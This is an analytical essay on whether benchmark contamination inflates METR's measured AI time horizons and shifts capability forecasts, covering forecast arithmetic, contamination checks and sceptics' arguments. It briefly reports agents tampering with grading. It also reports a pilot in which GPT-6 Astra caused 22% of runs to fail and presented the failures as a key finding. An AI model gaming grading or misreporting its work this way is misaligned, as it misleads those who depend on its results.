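Suppose recall makes every measured horizon too long by the same factor $k$. The true horizon is then always $1/k$ of the measured one, and it needs $\log_2 k$ more doublings to reach any given length. If the doubling time is $d$, the forecast date moves by

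$$\text{delay} = d \log_2 k$$

The table applies this to a horizon of 167 hours, or one month of full-time work. It starts from 27 hours in November 2026 and assumes the 3.6-month doubling continues. The last column shows the delay under METR's older long-run doubling time of 196 days.

| Measured horizon too long by | True horizon now | Delay at 3.6 months | Date of a 167-hour horizon | Delay at 196 days |
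|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 27 hours | 0 | September 2027 | 0 |
| 1.5 times | 18 hours | 2.1 months | November 2027 | 3.8 months |
| 2 times | 13.5 hours | 3.6 months | December 2027 | 6.4 months |
| 10 times | 2.7 hours | 12.0 months | September 2028 | 21.4 months |

The dates illustrate the arithmetic and are not predictions. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), warns against inferring much from horizons of months or years. Long projects usually involve working with other people, which METR's tasks do not.

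A modest amount of recall would produce a fairly small $k$. Suppose a model passes 60% of four-hour tasks and 50% of six-hour tasks, and recall accounts for 10 percentage points at both lengths. Without recall it would pass 50% of the four-hour tasks, so its true horizon is four hours instead of six. The error is a factor of 1.5, which delays the forecast by about two months.

Other errors in level may be larger. METR's human times come from people who are new to each task, while a company's own engineers know its code. If maintainers' speed advantage of 5 to 18 times applied everywhere, the forecast date for replacing a month of a maintainer's work would be 8 to 15 months later. That is still a fairly small correction, because the time horizon doubles so quickly.

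### When recall distorts the trend

A constant error leaves the doubling time unchanged, since multiplying every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up without changing its slope. The slope is wrong only if the inflation itself changes over time. With doubling times in months,

$$\frac{12}{d_{\mathrm{measured}}} = \frac{12}{d_{\mathrm{true}}} + g$$

where $g$ is the number of times per year that the inflation factor $k$ doubles. A measured doubling time of 3.6 months means 3.33 doublings a year. If $k$ rises from 1 to 2 during the year, one of those doublings comes from recall, and the true doubling time is about 5.1 months. If $k$ falls from 2 to 1, the true horizon doubles 4.33 times, or once every 2.8 months.

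People copy public answers, so later models train on more copies of them. Singh and colleagues also found that larger models gain more from contamination when they still have room to improve. Successively larger models tested on one public benchmark could therefore appear to improve faster than they really do.

Recall's contribution to scores could also fall. Once a model can solve nearly every task without recall, recall can add little to its score, which probably explains part of the shrinking loss from contamination on SWE-bench Verified. Organizations can also replace public tasks with private ones. Progress would then look slower than it was, because recall would have raised only the older scores.

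The same benefit from recall can inflate METR's measured horizons by different amounts, depending on the shape of METR's curve. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were not much easier for models than tasks taking 30 minutes. In that range, a small gain in ability lengthens the measured horizon a lot, so a fixed benefit from recall would have inflated the horizons of models in that range more than those of later models. On its own, this would make growth since then look too slow. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

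The wide range of task lengths limits how much such errors can distort the long-run trend. The METR author notes that task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. If recall gave no help on the shortest tasks but inflated horizons tenfold on the longest, true growth over that range would still be a thousandfold. That is 10 doublings instead of 13.3, so the doubling time would be a third longer. The same error would distort estimates of a recent speedup more, because they rely on a much narrower range of lengths.

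*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reaches a similar result for errors in the human times. A plausible systematic error moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. This is not direct evidence about recall, which could change from one model to the next while the human times stay fixed.

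### How METR and Epoch AI deal with contamination

METR keeps some of its tasks private and runs open models on them only through providers that don't retain the data. It also uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which a model may have passed by a trick instead of doing the task, and several people review the flagged runs. These checks can catch an agent that looks up an answer or tampers with the grading. They are less suited to catching recall, because a solution written from memory can look like ordinary good work.

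Many of METR's earlier tasks were not private. Witkin reports that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's software tasks, had public solutions. METR's original measurements used only 46 of HCAST's task families. Witkin could identify 35 of these, of which 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public task descriptions but no public solutions.

Witkin argues that public solutions would have inflated success on some tasks more than others and could have distorted the trend. That is possible, but the direction depends on task length. The measured trend would be too steep if long tasks had public solutions more often, because later models would have gained most, and too shallow if short tasks did. Witkin does not report how many tasks of each length had public solutions. A model also may not recall a solution just because it is public.

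In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks. METR (2026) found the same long-run doubling time, 196 days, after combining the new estimates with old ones for the earliest models. This is mildly reassuring, but the larger set builds on the old one, so both could have the same contamination.

Epoch AI's main measure, described in its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time, so a leak in any one of them has less effect on the result. The combined scale offers less protection if a model has trained on the answers to many of the benchmarks, which is likely when those answers are public. Epoch AI also reviews individual benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that its October reviews rated one as verified and three as flawed, while four others lacked enough information for a verdict.

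A single index can also hide differences that matter to a buyer. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall index of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 an index of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164.

### Two similar indices and a 17-point gap

Epoch AI also tests models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics, analyzing data and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. A score of 65% means the output met 65% of the requirements, and the task would be safe to hand over only at 100%.

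In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, but their work could contain serious mistakes. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November with six newer models, none of which met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had nearly equal scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Astra averaged 65% on Epoch AI's work, 17 points below Fable.

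Recall could explain this gap, but the evidence for that is weak. If public benchmark answers had helped Astra more than Fable, the two could tie on the index and still score differently on internal work. But the models may just differ in skills that benchmarks rarely test, such as visual design and judgment. The October round also had only 11 tasks, so if they count equally, the 17-point gap amounts to less than two tasks.

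Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful AI systems are in practice. Benchmarks often compare AI systems with earlier ones instead of with people, they favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Only training for the test resembles recall, and it also includes practice on similar problems without the answers.

This kind of practice is also a problem for private benchmarks. The METR author points out that developers can turn any automatically graded task into a training exercise. A model that has practiced on thousands of similar exercises is generalizing when it solves a new one, but its skill may not extend to work that software can't grade. Keeping a benchmark's answers private prevents the model from recalling them, but it doesn't make the tasks representative of that work.

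### What sceptics and those expecting fast progress infer

Sceptics are right that a high score on a public benchmark can overstate how well a model will handle private, unfamiliar code, and that a rising score doesn't by itself prove rising skill. Witkin goes further and argues that METR's measurements support no meaningful conclusions, though mainly because of how METR collected its human completion times. Witkin considers contamination a minor problem by comparison.

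It doesn't follow from recall that models can't generalize, as their successes on unpublished tasks and in rare programming languages show.

Recall also doesn't easily explain the growth in horizons. The longest measured horizon grew about 27-fold between March 2025 and November 2026. If inflation from recall had tripled in that time, true growth would still have been ninefold. Recall could explain all of the growth only if it inflated the latest horizons 27 times as much as the earlier ones. The change to harder tasks makes this comparison rough, but nothing in the evidence on recall suggests an increase of that size.

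People who expect fast progress can fairly reply that a constant error shifts a forecast by only months. They can also point to forecasts that turned out too low. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). By early March, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, although the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The 27-hour horizon reported in November exceeded the prediction, though it was measured on a different set of tasks.

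A forecast that comes true, or proves too cautious, shows that the measured trend continued, but recall may still have inflated the scores. The forecast and the result come from the same kind of test, so the forecast would look just as good if recall inflated both equally.

The trend also doesn't necessarily extend to all software work. Epoch AI's analysis of recent progress found clear speedups mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where developers have focused their training and software can check the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November METR update included tasks that depend more on judgment. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

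Forecasts of distant dates depend much more on assumptions about the trend than on recall. The METR author cites a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how quickly AI may advance. Changing a single assumption about how horizon growth speeds up can move the model's date for the first "Automated Coder" between 2028 and 2050. At the current doubling time, even a constant tenfold error from recall would move a forecast by only one year.
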